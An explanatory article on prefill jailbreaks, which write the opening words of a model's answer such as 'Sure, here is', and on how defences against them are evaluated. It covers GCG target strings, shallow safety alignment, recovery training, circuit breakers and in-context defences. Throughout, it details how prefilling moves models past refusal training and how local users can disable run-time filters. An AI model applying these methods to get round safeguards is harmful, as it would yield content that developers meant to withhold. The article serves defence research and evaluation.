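# Testing jailbreak defences against many answer openings instead of one standard phrase

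## What it means to test a defence with a prefilled answer

Large language models are programs that generate text in reply to a request. Before release, developers train most of them to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is a manipulation that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. A jailbreak defence is training, or a mechanism that runs alongside the model, meant to keep the model refusing despite such manipulation.

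In one common test of a defence, the tester leaves the request unchanged but writes the first few words of the model's reply, usually "Sure, here is". Researchers call these words a prefill. The model continues from there, and the defence passes if the model breaks off and refuses. An acceptance phrase is an opening in which the model appears to agree to the request, and "Sure, here is" became the standard one between 2023 and 2025.

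### How a model continues an answer it did not begin

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model takes in the whole text so far, which means the user's request and whatever part of the answer already exists, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the probability of the token at step *t* as

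$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the request and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for all the answer tokens before that step.

Nothing in this formula depends on where the earlier tokens came from. Underneath, a chat is one long text in which markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, and any words after that second marker enter the calculation as the start of the answer. A tester who prefills an answer fixes its first *k* tokens, and the model chooses only from token *k* + 1 onwards:

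$$y_{k+1} \sim P(y_{k+1} \mid \text{request}, \text{prefill})$$

The sign ~ means the software draws the token from that distribution. Every later token depends on the request, the prefill and the tokens the model has already added.

Prefilling has ordinary uses. Google's developer documentation gives the example of a request to translate "Hello world" into Spanish, with the answer already opened by the word "Translation:". This opening makes the Spanish words the most likely continuation, where the model might otherwise begin with an introductory sentence. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, customers also used prefills to force an answer into a fixed data format, resume a reply that had broken off, and avoid unnecessary refusals. A prefilling jailbreak works in the same way as this last use, because the same few words work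 whether or not the refusal was necessary.

Suppose a bookshop has trained its chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a customer asks who the murderer is. The figures here are invented. The chatbot puts nearly all its probability on first words that lead into a refusal, and the chance that it opens with "Sure, here is" is one in a thousand. If it ever did open that way, though, it would go on to name the murderer nine times in ten, because in almost all the text that a model learns from, "Sure, here is" comes just before the thing promised. The chance of a spoiler by this route is the product of two factors:

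$$P(\text{phrase and spoiler} \mid \text{request}) = P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\text{spoiler} \mid \text{request}, \text{phrase})$$

The chance of a spoiler is therefore 0.001 × 0.9, or nine in ten thousand conversations. A prefill sets the first factor to 1, which raises the chance to 0.9.

The bookshop's training changed the first factor and hardly affected the second. According to Struppek and colleagues, the safety training of real models often works similarly. It teaches a model to give high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful request, and an affirmative opening moves the model past the point where that training applies. The prefill test therefore measures the second factor, which ordinary use almost never exposes.

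### Refusals, judges and the attack success rate

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, typically using examples of such requests paired with refusals. The defences under test usually add something to it. Some add further training, for instance on answers that start to comply and then switch to refusing. Others operate at run time, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block potentially harmful content. A run-time filter protects a model only while it stays on its developer's servers. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it locally can switch the filter off, as Struppek and colleagues point out, so a model with published weights (the learned numbers that make it work) has to rely mainly on its training.

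To score a test, a judge decides whether each answer is harmful. The judge may be a person but is usually another language model. Struppek and colleagues used two judges. The first rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help someone carry out the harmful request, and the second gave a yes or no. An attack counted as successful only if the first judge's rating reached 80% of the maximum (a 4 or a 5) and the second judge agreed. Both judges read the request and the model's continuation but not the prefill, so that agreeable words written by the tester could not count against the model. Judges make mistakes, and the score also depends on the threshold.

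The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{requests that drew a harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests in the test}}$$

A low ASR under attack is the usual evidence that a defence works. ASR counts harmful answers rather than missing refusals, so a model can open with agreement, say something general and harmless, and score as safe. The distinction matters more now that some developers train models to give a safe partial answer where older models would have refused outright. The ASR under a prefill also needs a baseline, because some models answer a fair number of harmful requests without any attack. Struppek and colleagues therefore sent each request as many times without a prefill as with one.

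### The same phrase as a target and as a prefill

Acceptance phrases have a second use in jailbreak research, and papers do not always keep the two apart. In a prefill test the phrase is something the model receives. In the other use it is something the model has to produce. An automated attack alters the user's message, often by adding text that looks like gibberish, and searches for the version that makes the model most likely to open its own answer with the phrase. The phrase is then a target string. If the altered message is *x*′ and the phrase has *k* tokens, the search tries to raise

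$$P(\text{phrase} \mid x') = \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(y_i \mid x', y_{<i})$$

which is the probability of the phrase's first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. A target string is convenient because a computer can work out this number directly, without generating and judging a full answer for every version of the message. It is only a stand-in for success. A model may write "Sure, here is" and then decline, or comply without ever writing it, so a judge still has to read the finished answer.

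In the bookshop example, the attack on the message tries to raise the first factor, while the prefill skips it. A defence can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. A filter that strips odd strings out of incoming messages may stop the automated attack completely, but it does nothing about a prefill, which tampers with the answer and leaves the message clean. Conversely, a model trained to recover and refuse after the words "Sure, here is" passes the prefill test with that phrase, but an altered message may still lead it to open some other way and comply. Some attacks combine the two methods, which is one more reason for a paper to state which of them its ASR refers to.

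### Who can write the start of an answer

A test's threat model is its assumption about what the attacker can do. A test that uses prefilling assumes the attacker can write into the model's turn. Users of an ordinary chat app can't do this, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can, because the whole text passes through their own machine. Common programs for serving such models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) don't check by default whose turn comes last, according to Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro. Programmers can also reach a closed model through its developer's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. What they can do there depends on the provider, and the rules became much stricter during 2026.

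Anthropic used to recommend prefilling, and told developers in an earlier guide that a few prefilled sentences could vastly improve Claude's performance. The feature did not work when the model was set to reason at length before answering. From the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview onwards, a request that ends in a partly written answer returns an error. Anthropic's reason is that newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. Older models still accept prefills, but fewer of them remain. In its *Release notes*, Anthropic sets November 30 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also warns there that prefills in code written for Claude Haiku 4.5 can cause errors on its successor, Haiku 5.5, which was released on October 7, 2026.

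Google made the same change a little later. Its API rejects prefills for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and, in Google's wording, all future Gemini releases. Google's cloud platform page, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, states the same restriction and gives the model's release date as July 21, 2026. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* repeats the instruction to remove prefilled turns. The restriction does not apply to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepted prefills when Do tested it. In September 2026, Google said it would keep serving the 2.5 models to existing users.

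The evidence for OpenAI's position comes from informal statements by its staff, made before the current models. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a thread on the company's developer forum, an engineer wrote that there were no plans to allow prefills. The engineer would have liked to offer them, but said prefilling was so effective that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". In *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies*, on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Sanders also wrote that OpenAI disables prefilling for safety, and he urged Anthropic to do the same. Someone at Anthropic replied that one reason the company still allowed it at the time was that "we think Constitutional Classifiers are robust to prefill".

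These blocks apply to an unfinished answer at the end of the conversation. Sanders notes that OpenAI lets developers insert a complete answer that the model never gave, and Anthropic still accepts inserted answers earlier in a conversation. The model then starts a new reply after the inserted answer, and the first token of that reply is not fixed in advance. This is a different test from a prefill and probably easier to pass, because the model can still open with a refusal.

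The distinction also matters for results obtained through third parties. Several companies often sell the same closed model, and they do not all apply the same checks. According to Do, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock rejected requests that ended in the model's turn, while Microsoft's Azure, reached through an intermediary program, accepted them for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Six of 420 attempts on GPT-4o succeeded. It is hard to say how many of these were prefills in the strict sense, because an interface can accept such a request and still treat the inserted words as a finished turn, and Do does not separate the two cases.

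### What the test can say about closed models

When a provider blocks prefills, an outsider's test measures only the interface, not the model. In Do's results, for example, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 0 out of 420 on Bedrock because no attempt reached it. Do also cites Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), who measured an attack success rate of 77% on the same model with the standard phrase. The two tests used different requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the zero is plainly not a result of the model's training. A table of success rates that mixes blocked and unblocked models will therefore overstate how well some models resist the attack.

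The developer of a closed model can prefill any answer opening, even if customers cannot, and has reason to do so. A manipulated message may get the model to write the first words of agreement itself, and prefilling those words is an easy way to find out what it would write next. This tests the model alone, whereas customers use it with input and output filters that may block a harmful continuation. For a closed model whose interface blocks prefilling, a high attack success rate (ASR) under prefilling therefore suggests that the model has little protection once it starts to agree, but it is a poor estimate of what an attacker could obtain. For an open-weight model, the ASR comes close to measuring the real exposure.

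A newer doubt applies to both open and closed models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues ask whether models can tell that someone has inserted or edited their earlier words. The formula for a prefilled answer does not rule this out. No label marks the inserted tokens as foreign, but the model may find them improbable as its own output, and "Sure, here is" is a very improbable opening to a request that the model would nearly always refuse. If a model refuses because it has noticed the tampering, its score may be a poor guide to how it would behave after writing the agreement itself.

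## 2023 to 2025: one phrase becomes the standard test, and defences pass it

"Sure, here is" entered jailbreak research through Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for text that, when added to a user's message, makes a model answer requests it normally refuses. The search targets an answer that begins with "Sure, here is" and then restates the request. For a harmless request, such as how to bake bread, the target would be "Sure, here is how to bake bread". Zou, Wang and colleagues also released AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, each paired with a target of this form.

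### Why the target was an agreement

People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already been telling models to begin with "sure". Zou and colleagues described this as only marginally successful in practice. They gave two reasons for not using a complete harmful answer as the target. A request has many possible answers, and the one a researcher writes down may be one the model would hardly ever produce. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted added text that would work on many.

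Earlier researchers had gone to the other extreme and targeted only the first token, which often worked on models that take images as well as text. With text alone, making a first token such as "sure" more likely doesn't ensure that the model answers the question. A message that told the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "sure" more likely. A target that restates the request keeps the answer on the subject without specifying its contents.

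The program scores each altered message *x*′ by a loss, a number that it tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = -\log P(\text{target} \mid x')$$

The loss falls towards zero as the target's probability rises towards 1. With natural logarithms, a target with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The loss measures only the model's agreement to answer, and Zou and colleagues expected the harmful content to follow.

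Later collections kept the format. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) provides 510 harmful behaviours and a common procedure for testing attacks and defences on them. Its version of GCG aims at an "affirmative target string" for each behaviour. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 behaviours, 18% of them from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition. Every row of its dataset has a target field containing an affirmative response to the request.

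### From target to prefill

These datasets already included an acceptance phrase for every request, so researchers could use it as a prefill without writing anything new. In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) described prefilling attacks as an emerging type in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and pointed to two other groups that had just used them.

Some tests reuse the target strings word for word. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) prefilled the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of HarmBench's target for each request. Its defence lowered the average ASR over five models and all five lengths from 49.6% to 21.7%, but left Meta's Llama 3 8B at between 83.5% and 87.5%. More often, researchers wrote their own openings in the same pattern. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024),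 which has the same first author as AdvBench, prefilled an agreement followed by a restatement of each request.

Mazeika and colleagues had built a defence that did well against the phrase as a target and badly against it as a prefill. They made this defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense or R2D2, by training a model against GCG while the attack kept updating its messages. Two of the losses in that training were

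$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - P(\text{target} \mid x')\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log P(\text{refusal} \mid x')$$

The first grows when the altered message makes the target string likely, and the second when it makes a fixed refusal unlikely. Both concern how the model opens its answer and don't directly address what it writes afterwards.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GCG had an ASR of 5.9% against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, until then one of the most resistant models. When the circuit-breaker researchers tested R2D2, they measured an ASR of 7.8% for GCG and 46.9% for the prefill. The model gave harmful answers to 16.5% of requests with no attack, so the prefill almost tripled the rate. R2D2 was also weak against attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. Mazeika and colleagues concluded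 that training against one kind of attack may not be enough, and that a more general defence may need training against several.

### The case for one shared phrase

Testing a single phrase is quick because a prefill test involves no search and takes only as long as the model takes to write its answer. GCG, by contrast, needed about 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce one test case for a model with 7 billion parameters, according to Mazeika and colleagues. With 300 requests, a tester has 300 answers to generate and judge for one phrase, and 6,000 for twenty.

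A fixed phrase is also easy to reproduce, while GCG is much less predictable. Qi and colleagues found that the GCG search sometimes failed to converge, so they ran it ten times on each model and reported the average of the three most successful runs. Another laboratory could follow the same instructions and get a noticeably different figure.

Mazeika and colleagues argued most strongly for comparability. They counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with few comparisons in common. One neglected setting, the number of tokens the tested model may write before the judge reads its answer, could alone change the ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512. If such a minor setting could change results that much, a different answer opening in every paper would have made comparison even harder.

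HarmBench did not standardise prefilling, as none of the attack methods in its first release writes into the model's answer. Researchers who ran a prefill test therefore decided for themselves how long the opening should be, whether it should restate the request and how to lay it out. "Sure, here is" was a convention, but two papers that both reported a "prefilling" score might have run rather different tests.

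Another argument for a simple test is that if a model gives harmful answers after the most obvious opening, the tester knows its training is weak and doesn't need a subtler test. Ordinary models failed in the circuit-breaker paper's 2024 tests, where the prefill succeeded on 95.0% of requests to Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and on 84.9% of requests to Llama 3 8B. Passing is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to refuse only after that particular opening, and later work found that many models would hardly ever begin an answer this way themselves.

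### Refusal training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues offered an explanation of why so few words could undo so much training. They argued that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, and they called this shallow safety alignment. (Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend.)

They first observed that a model's refusals nearly all open with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

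They then ran the prefill test in reverse, prefilling the opening of a refusal in the base versions of both models, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests with no prefill, and to 2.1% after the words "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model needs no safety training to continue a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text seldom turn into help. Safety training can therefore produce good scores just by making the first words of a refusal likely.

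To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token. They used harmful answers to the 330 requests, written by a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed by further training. At each position *k* they gave both models the same request *x* and the same earlier tokens of the harmful answer, and measured how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

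$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions differ more. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

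Qi and colleagues traced this to the way developers train models. In one part of training, the model learns to imitate answers people have written, and nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to help with something harmful and then refuses. Another part rewards or penalises the model's own answers. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what would follow one.

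The bookshop's chatbot has the same weakness, since its training made it unlikely to agree but hardly changed what it would write after agreeing. Prefill tests suggest that real models have this weakness too. With Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, the ASR rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers prefilled more of the harmful answer.

### Training a model to turn back

To remedy this, Qi and colleagues created the examples that ordinary training lacks, which they called safety recovery examples. Each one consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut the harmful answer off after *k* tokens, put the refusal directly after the cut, and trained the model to produce the refusal from that point. For the bookshop's chatbot, an equivalent answer would be "Sure, here is the ending. The murderer is I can't give away the ending of this book." Qi and colleagues acknowledge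 that such text is incoherent and that neither human writers nor the model would be likely to produce it.

They built the training set in four steps:

1. They collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from a published set of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and made sure that none of them appeared in the tests.
2. Llama 2 7B Chat wrote a refusal for each request, and a copy of the model with its safety training undone wrote a harmful answer.
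3. For each use of an example they drew a cut-off point. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise they drew *k* at random from 1 to 100.
4. They added harmless requests with the original model's own answers, so that the model would not lose its usefulness or start refusing everything.

Training then adjusted the model's weights, written θ, to minimise

$$\alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\left[-\log P_\theta(a \mid q)\right]$$

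Here 𝔼 is the average over the training examples, *h*<sub>≤*k*</sub> is the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, and *q* and *a* are a harmless request and its original answer. The first term is large when the model gives the refusal a low probability after a harmful opening. This term covers only the refusal's tokens, so it doesn't train the model to write the harmful opening. The second term is large when the model drifts from its original answers to harmless requests. The weight α was 0.2, and each training step used 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones.

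Qi and colleagues reused the 330 HEx-PHI requests and prefilled the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 tokens of the harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. A GPT-4 model scored the results from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Tokens prefilled | ASR before the extra training | ASR after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
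| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The first five prefilled tokens accounted for most of the attack's success against the original model, and another 35 raised the success rate by only about 15 percentage points. After the extra training, the longest prefill succeeded on about 15 of the 330 requests, down from about 188. The training reduced usefulness only slightly. A judge comparing each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model preferred the original model's answers 51.8% of the time and the retrained model's 49.5% of the time.

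This is a stronger test than a single fixed phrase because the 330 openings all differed, came from a different model than the training answers, and belonged to requests that the retrained model had not seen. But like the openings used in training, they were all the starts of harmful answers, and their four lengths all fell within the training range of 1 to 100 tokens. Each request was also paired with only one harmful answer, cut at different points, so the results don't show whether a model that resisted one opening would have resisted the opening of a different answer to the same request. The paper uses "Sure, here is" as an example and describes it as the usual target of automated attacks, but the test did not include it as a separate prefill.

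The same model improved less against GCG. On the 330 requests, that attack's ASR fell by about half, from 36.5% to 18.4%, while the prefill rates fell by more than nine-tenths. The comparison is loose because the two tests differed in other ways, including the standing instructions given to the model, but it fits the general pattern that a defence improves most on tests that resemble its training. Qi and colleagues presented the method as a first step and expected that attacks designed with it in mind might defeat it.

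Other training methods can also affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer, up to position 128. The paper's method, Staged-Competence, produced about three times as much total suppression as a standard method. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

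### Circuit breakers and other changes inside the model

Qi and colleagues trained a model on the words it should write after a bad start. Zou and colleagues' circuit-breaker method instead changes the model's representations of harmful text, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. The method trains the model so that these representations no longer resemble those of the original model, which makes it hard for the model to continue a harmful answer.

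The training uses two losses. If *r*<sub>old</sub> is the original model's representation of a piece of text and *r*<sub>new</sub> is that of the model in training, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0, \cos(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}})\right) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \lVert r_{\text{old}} - r_{\text{new}} \rVert_2$$

The first loss applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so this loss pushes the new representation towards a right angle with the old one. The second loss applies to ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, to refusals. It penalises distance between the two representations, which keeps the model as it was. The first loss starts at full weight and falls to half during training, while the second rises from zero to the same level. Training took 150 steps, or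 about 20 minutes on one data-centre processor.

The harmful training text came from a model without safeguards. Zou and colleagues removed examples that closely resembled the HarmBench test requests. They do not describe how the training answers began, so it is unclear how many opened with an acceptance phrase.

For the prefill test, they used the same wording for every request, made up of a slightly contracted form of the standard phrase, a restatement of the request, and some closing punctuation and layout. They had noticed that this ending made the attack stronger, an early sign that trivial details of a prefill affect the score. They also remarked that the beginning of a harmful answer can work better than a generic agreement. Their table still gives only one prefill figure for each model. That figure fell from 95.0% to 4.9% for Mistral 7B and from 84.9% to 3.3% for Llama 3 8B. Cygnet,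 a further version of Llama 3 that combined circuit breakers with related methods, scored 0.0%.

Without an attack, the original Mistral 7B already gave harmful answers to 57.8% of requests, so the prefill accounted for only part of its 95.0% rate. With circuit breakers, the rate was 4.9% with or without the prefill. The original Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 12.4% of requests without an attack, so the prefill accounted for most of its harmful answers under attack. The defence modestly increased refusals of ordinary requests, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral 7B and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B.

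Zou and colleagues claimed that the method holds up against attacks that were not used in training. They tested it against nine kinds of attack, so the wording of a single prefill affects their claim about prefilling but not the general claim. In one example they examined, the representations began to change while the model was still processing the prefill, before it had generated any text. That prefill named the harmful subject, as the standard phrase does when it restates the request, so an opening that leaves the subject out might trigger the defence later or less reliably.

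Latent adversarial training, the method used in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), also works on representations. At each training step, a program looks for a small disturbance to the model's internal numbers that would push it towards harmful behaviour, then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves safely despite the disturbance. The method does not need a list of attack phrases, because these disturbances stand in for attacks that nobody has written yet.

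*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) returns to training on words and combines two aims in one loss. One part trains the model to refuse, using extra examples similar to those of Qi and colleagues. The other part, unlearning, lowers the probability of the harmful answers themselves. The loss is meant to fix a weakness in direct preference optimisation, a common training method that shows a model pairs of better and worse answers. Under that method, the push towards the safe answer fades as the gap between the two answers widens. The new loss keeps the push steady, and a second version gives more weight to some tokens of the refusal than to others. In the bookshop example, unlearning would lower the chance that the chatbot names the murderer after agreeing to do so.

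### Refusal demonstrations in the prompt

In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried a defence that doesn't change the model's weights. Language models tend to imitate examples in the text they are given, which researchers call in-context learning. An operator can therefore place a few demonstrations, each a harmful request with a suitable answer, before the user's request. The defence needs very few resources but, like a run-time filter, offers no protection once someone runs the model on their own machine.

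Xue and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration. In the first kind, the answer was a plain refusal. In the second, it began by agreeing and then turned to a refusal with a word such as "however". They tested nine open-weight models with a prefill of six tokens. These are the results for five of the models on AdvBench requests, with a language model as the judge:

| Model | No demonstrations | Plain refusals | Agreement, then refusal |
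|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 22.3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 84.8% |

Plain refusals helped Falcon a lot but did little for the other models. This is expected if alignment is shallow, because a plain refusal shows the model how to begin an answer, and the prefill has already begun it. Demonstrations that started to comply and then refused worked on every model in the table except Mistral. Drawing those answers from a varied pool lowered Mistral's figure further, to 63.1%.

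The results depended heavily on the requests, the judge and the attack. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the turning demonstrations barely changed the attack success rate, which was 68.7% with them and 68.2% without them for Vicuna 7B, and 41.3% and 42.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. Xue and colleagues suggest that demonstrations work best when they resemble the request. On AdvBench, before any defence, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 73.1% when judged only by checking for refusal phrases, but 22.9% when judged by the language model. Combining the prefill with a manipulated request also weakened the defence. On JailbreakBench requests, this raised the success rate for Vicuna 7B with the varied demonstrations from 10% to between 72% and 78%. Most of the models also began to refuse harmless requests, which Xue and colleagues regard as the main obstacle to using the method.

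### How many openings stood behind each result

The table below compares the prefill tests for four of the defences. The R2D2 figure comes from the circuit-breaker paper, which tested only the finished model.

| Defence | Prefill in the test | Variety of prefills | Similar openings in the defence? | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples, Qi and colleagues | Start of a harmful answer | One answer per request, cut at four lengths | Yes, from a different model | Llama 2 7B Chat: 42.1–57.0% before, 2.8–4.5% after |
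| Circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues | Standard phrase with the request restated | One wording | Harmful answers, with openings not described | Mistral 7B: 95.0% before, 4.9% after. Llama 3 8B: 84.9% before, 3.3% after |
| R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues | Standard phrase with the request restated | One wording | Yes, as target strings | 46.9% after |
| Turning demonstrations, Xue and colleagues | Short agreement | One length, six tokens | Yes, the demonstrations begin by agreeing | Vicuna 7B: 92.5% before, 15.2% after. Mistral 7B: 95.4% before, 84.8% after |

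The prefill tests of circuit breakers and R2D2 used only one wording. R2D2 failed, giving harmful answers to nearly half of all requests, and that is enough to show it is vulnerable. Circuit breakers passed with a rate of 3.3%, but that rate doesn't directly measure how well the defence works after other openings. Qi and colleagues tested many texts, but all of a single kind. None of these papers reports how many requests would have drawn a harmful answer after at least one of several openings.

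Three of the four defences also trained on openings like those in the test. This is a reasonable way to train, but it makes a good score harder to interpret, and some later researchers deliberately kept the training and test openings separate. *INSEP* (2026), for example, trains with openings from a pool of 86 and tests with two forms from outside it.

An experiment with a harmless rule had already shown that a defence can pass a test on unseen examples and still be weak. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) trained three models never to write the word "purple". The rule was so simple that a failure could not be due to a vague definition of harm or a mistaken judge. The best-trained versions avoided the word in answer to every ordinary test question, but when the researchers attacked them with GCG, using "Purple" as the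 target string, the models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then trained the models on ten of the texts that GCG had found and tested them on ten new texts from the same search. All three models avoided the word every time. When the researchers ran the search again against the newly trained models, the defence's success rates dropped to 8.7%, 0% and 7.7%. The earlier perfect score reflected the fact that the test texts, though new to the models, came from the same source as the training texts. None of the four prefill tests in the table included the equivalent last step of choosing new openings after seeing which ones the defended model had learned to refuse.

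## December 2024 to 2025: evidence that the phrase measures robustness badly

Researchers who tested defences in 2023 and 2024 used "Sure, here is" without examining the phrase. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2025) examined it in *AdvPrefix*, which was first posted in December 2024 and appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a year later. The paper proposes better targets for automated attacks, but it also matters for measurement because it shows how much an attack's score depends on the opening the attack aims for.

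Zhu and colleagues criticised the phrase as a target string on two grounds. They called it misspecified, because a model can write it and then give an incomplete or off-topic answer. They also called it overconstrained, because a model can give a harmful answer without writing it, and models such as Llama 3 rarely begin with "Sure". Either fault can make an attack fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's safety, and a tester who takes that failure as a sign of robustness will overrate the model.

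### What the phrase stands in for

An attacker who has altered a message to *x*′ cares about the probability that the model gives any harmful answer at all. If *H* is the set of all complete answers that a judge would call harmful, that probability is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x') = \sum_{y \in H} P(y \mid x')$$

Nobody can compute this sum because *H* contains too many answers, so the usual attack replaces it with *P*(*p* | *x*′), the probability of one fixed opening *p*.

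Zhu and colleagues kept the idea of aiming at an opening but also tried a set of *m* openings, any of which would do:

$$P(p^{(1)} \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } p^{(m)} \mid x') = \sum_{j=1}^{m} P(p^{(j)} \mid x')$$

The sum is correct only if no opening in the set is the beginning of another. Otherwise it would count some answers twice.

The three quantities can differ widely in the bookshop example. Suppose an altered message gets the chatbot to give away the ending in 30 conversations out of 100, but only 5 of the 100 answers open with "Sure, here is". The probability of a spoiler is then 30%, while the probability of the phrase is 5%. The phrase is misspecified because 3 of the 5 answers that open with it contain no spoiler, and overconstrained because 28 of the 30 spoilers open some other way. Four well-chosen openings might cover 25 conversations, 22 of them with spoilers. Their combined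 probability would then be 25%, much closer to the 30% probability of a spoiler.

Other researchers made the same criticisms. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues observed that it is often easy to make an agreeing opening likely, but that the model frequently doesn't finish the answer in a harmful way. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) treats the fixed opening as a superfluous constraint because it differs from how jailbroken models answer. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) wrote that openings of the standard form are out of distribution for many modern models, meaning unlike the text those models produce. These papers are not fully independent support, because Beyer and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues for that point and their paper shares an author with the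 one by Geisler and colleagues. Beyer and colleagues also found that many common ways of tuning a message have little effect on how harmful the answers are.

### Measuring how natural an opening is

To say that a model "seldom" begins a certain way, a tester needs a number. The usual one is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

$$\text{NLL}(p \mid x) = -\log P(p \mid x) = -\sum_{i} \log P(p_i \mid x, p_{<i})$$

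The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an opening is the same calculation as the loss that GCG minimises, but taken before any attack has changed the message. A low NLL means that the model might well have written the opening by itself. A natural prefill is an opening with a low NLL, close to how the tested model usually starts its answers.

Take the request "How do I bake bread?" and a model that likes to begin with the subject. With invented probabilities for each token, two openings compare as follows:

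| Opening | Probability of each token in turn | Probability of the opening | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure, here is" | 0.01, 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.00054 | 7.5 |
| "Bread needs four ingredients" | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.027 | 3.6 |

The difference of 3.9 means the model is 50 times as likely to write the second opening as the first. Most of the gap comes from the word "Sure", which this model hardly ever uses to start an answer.

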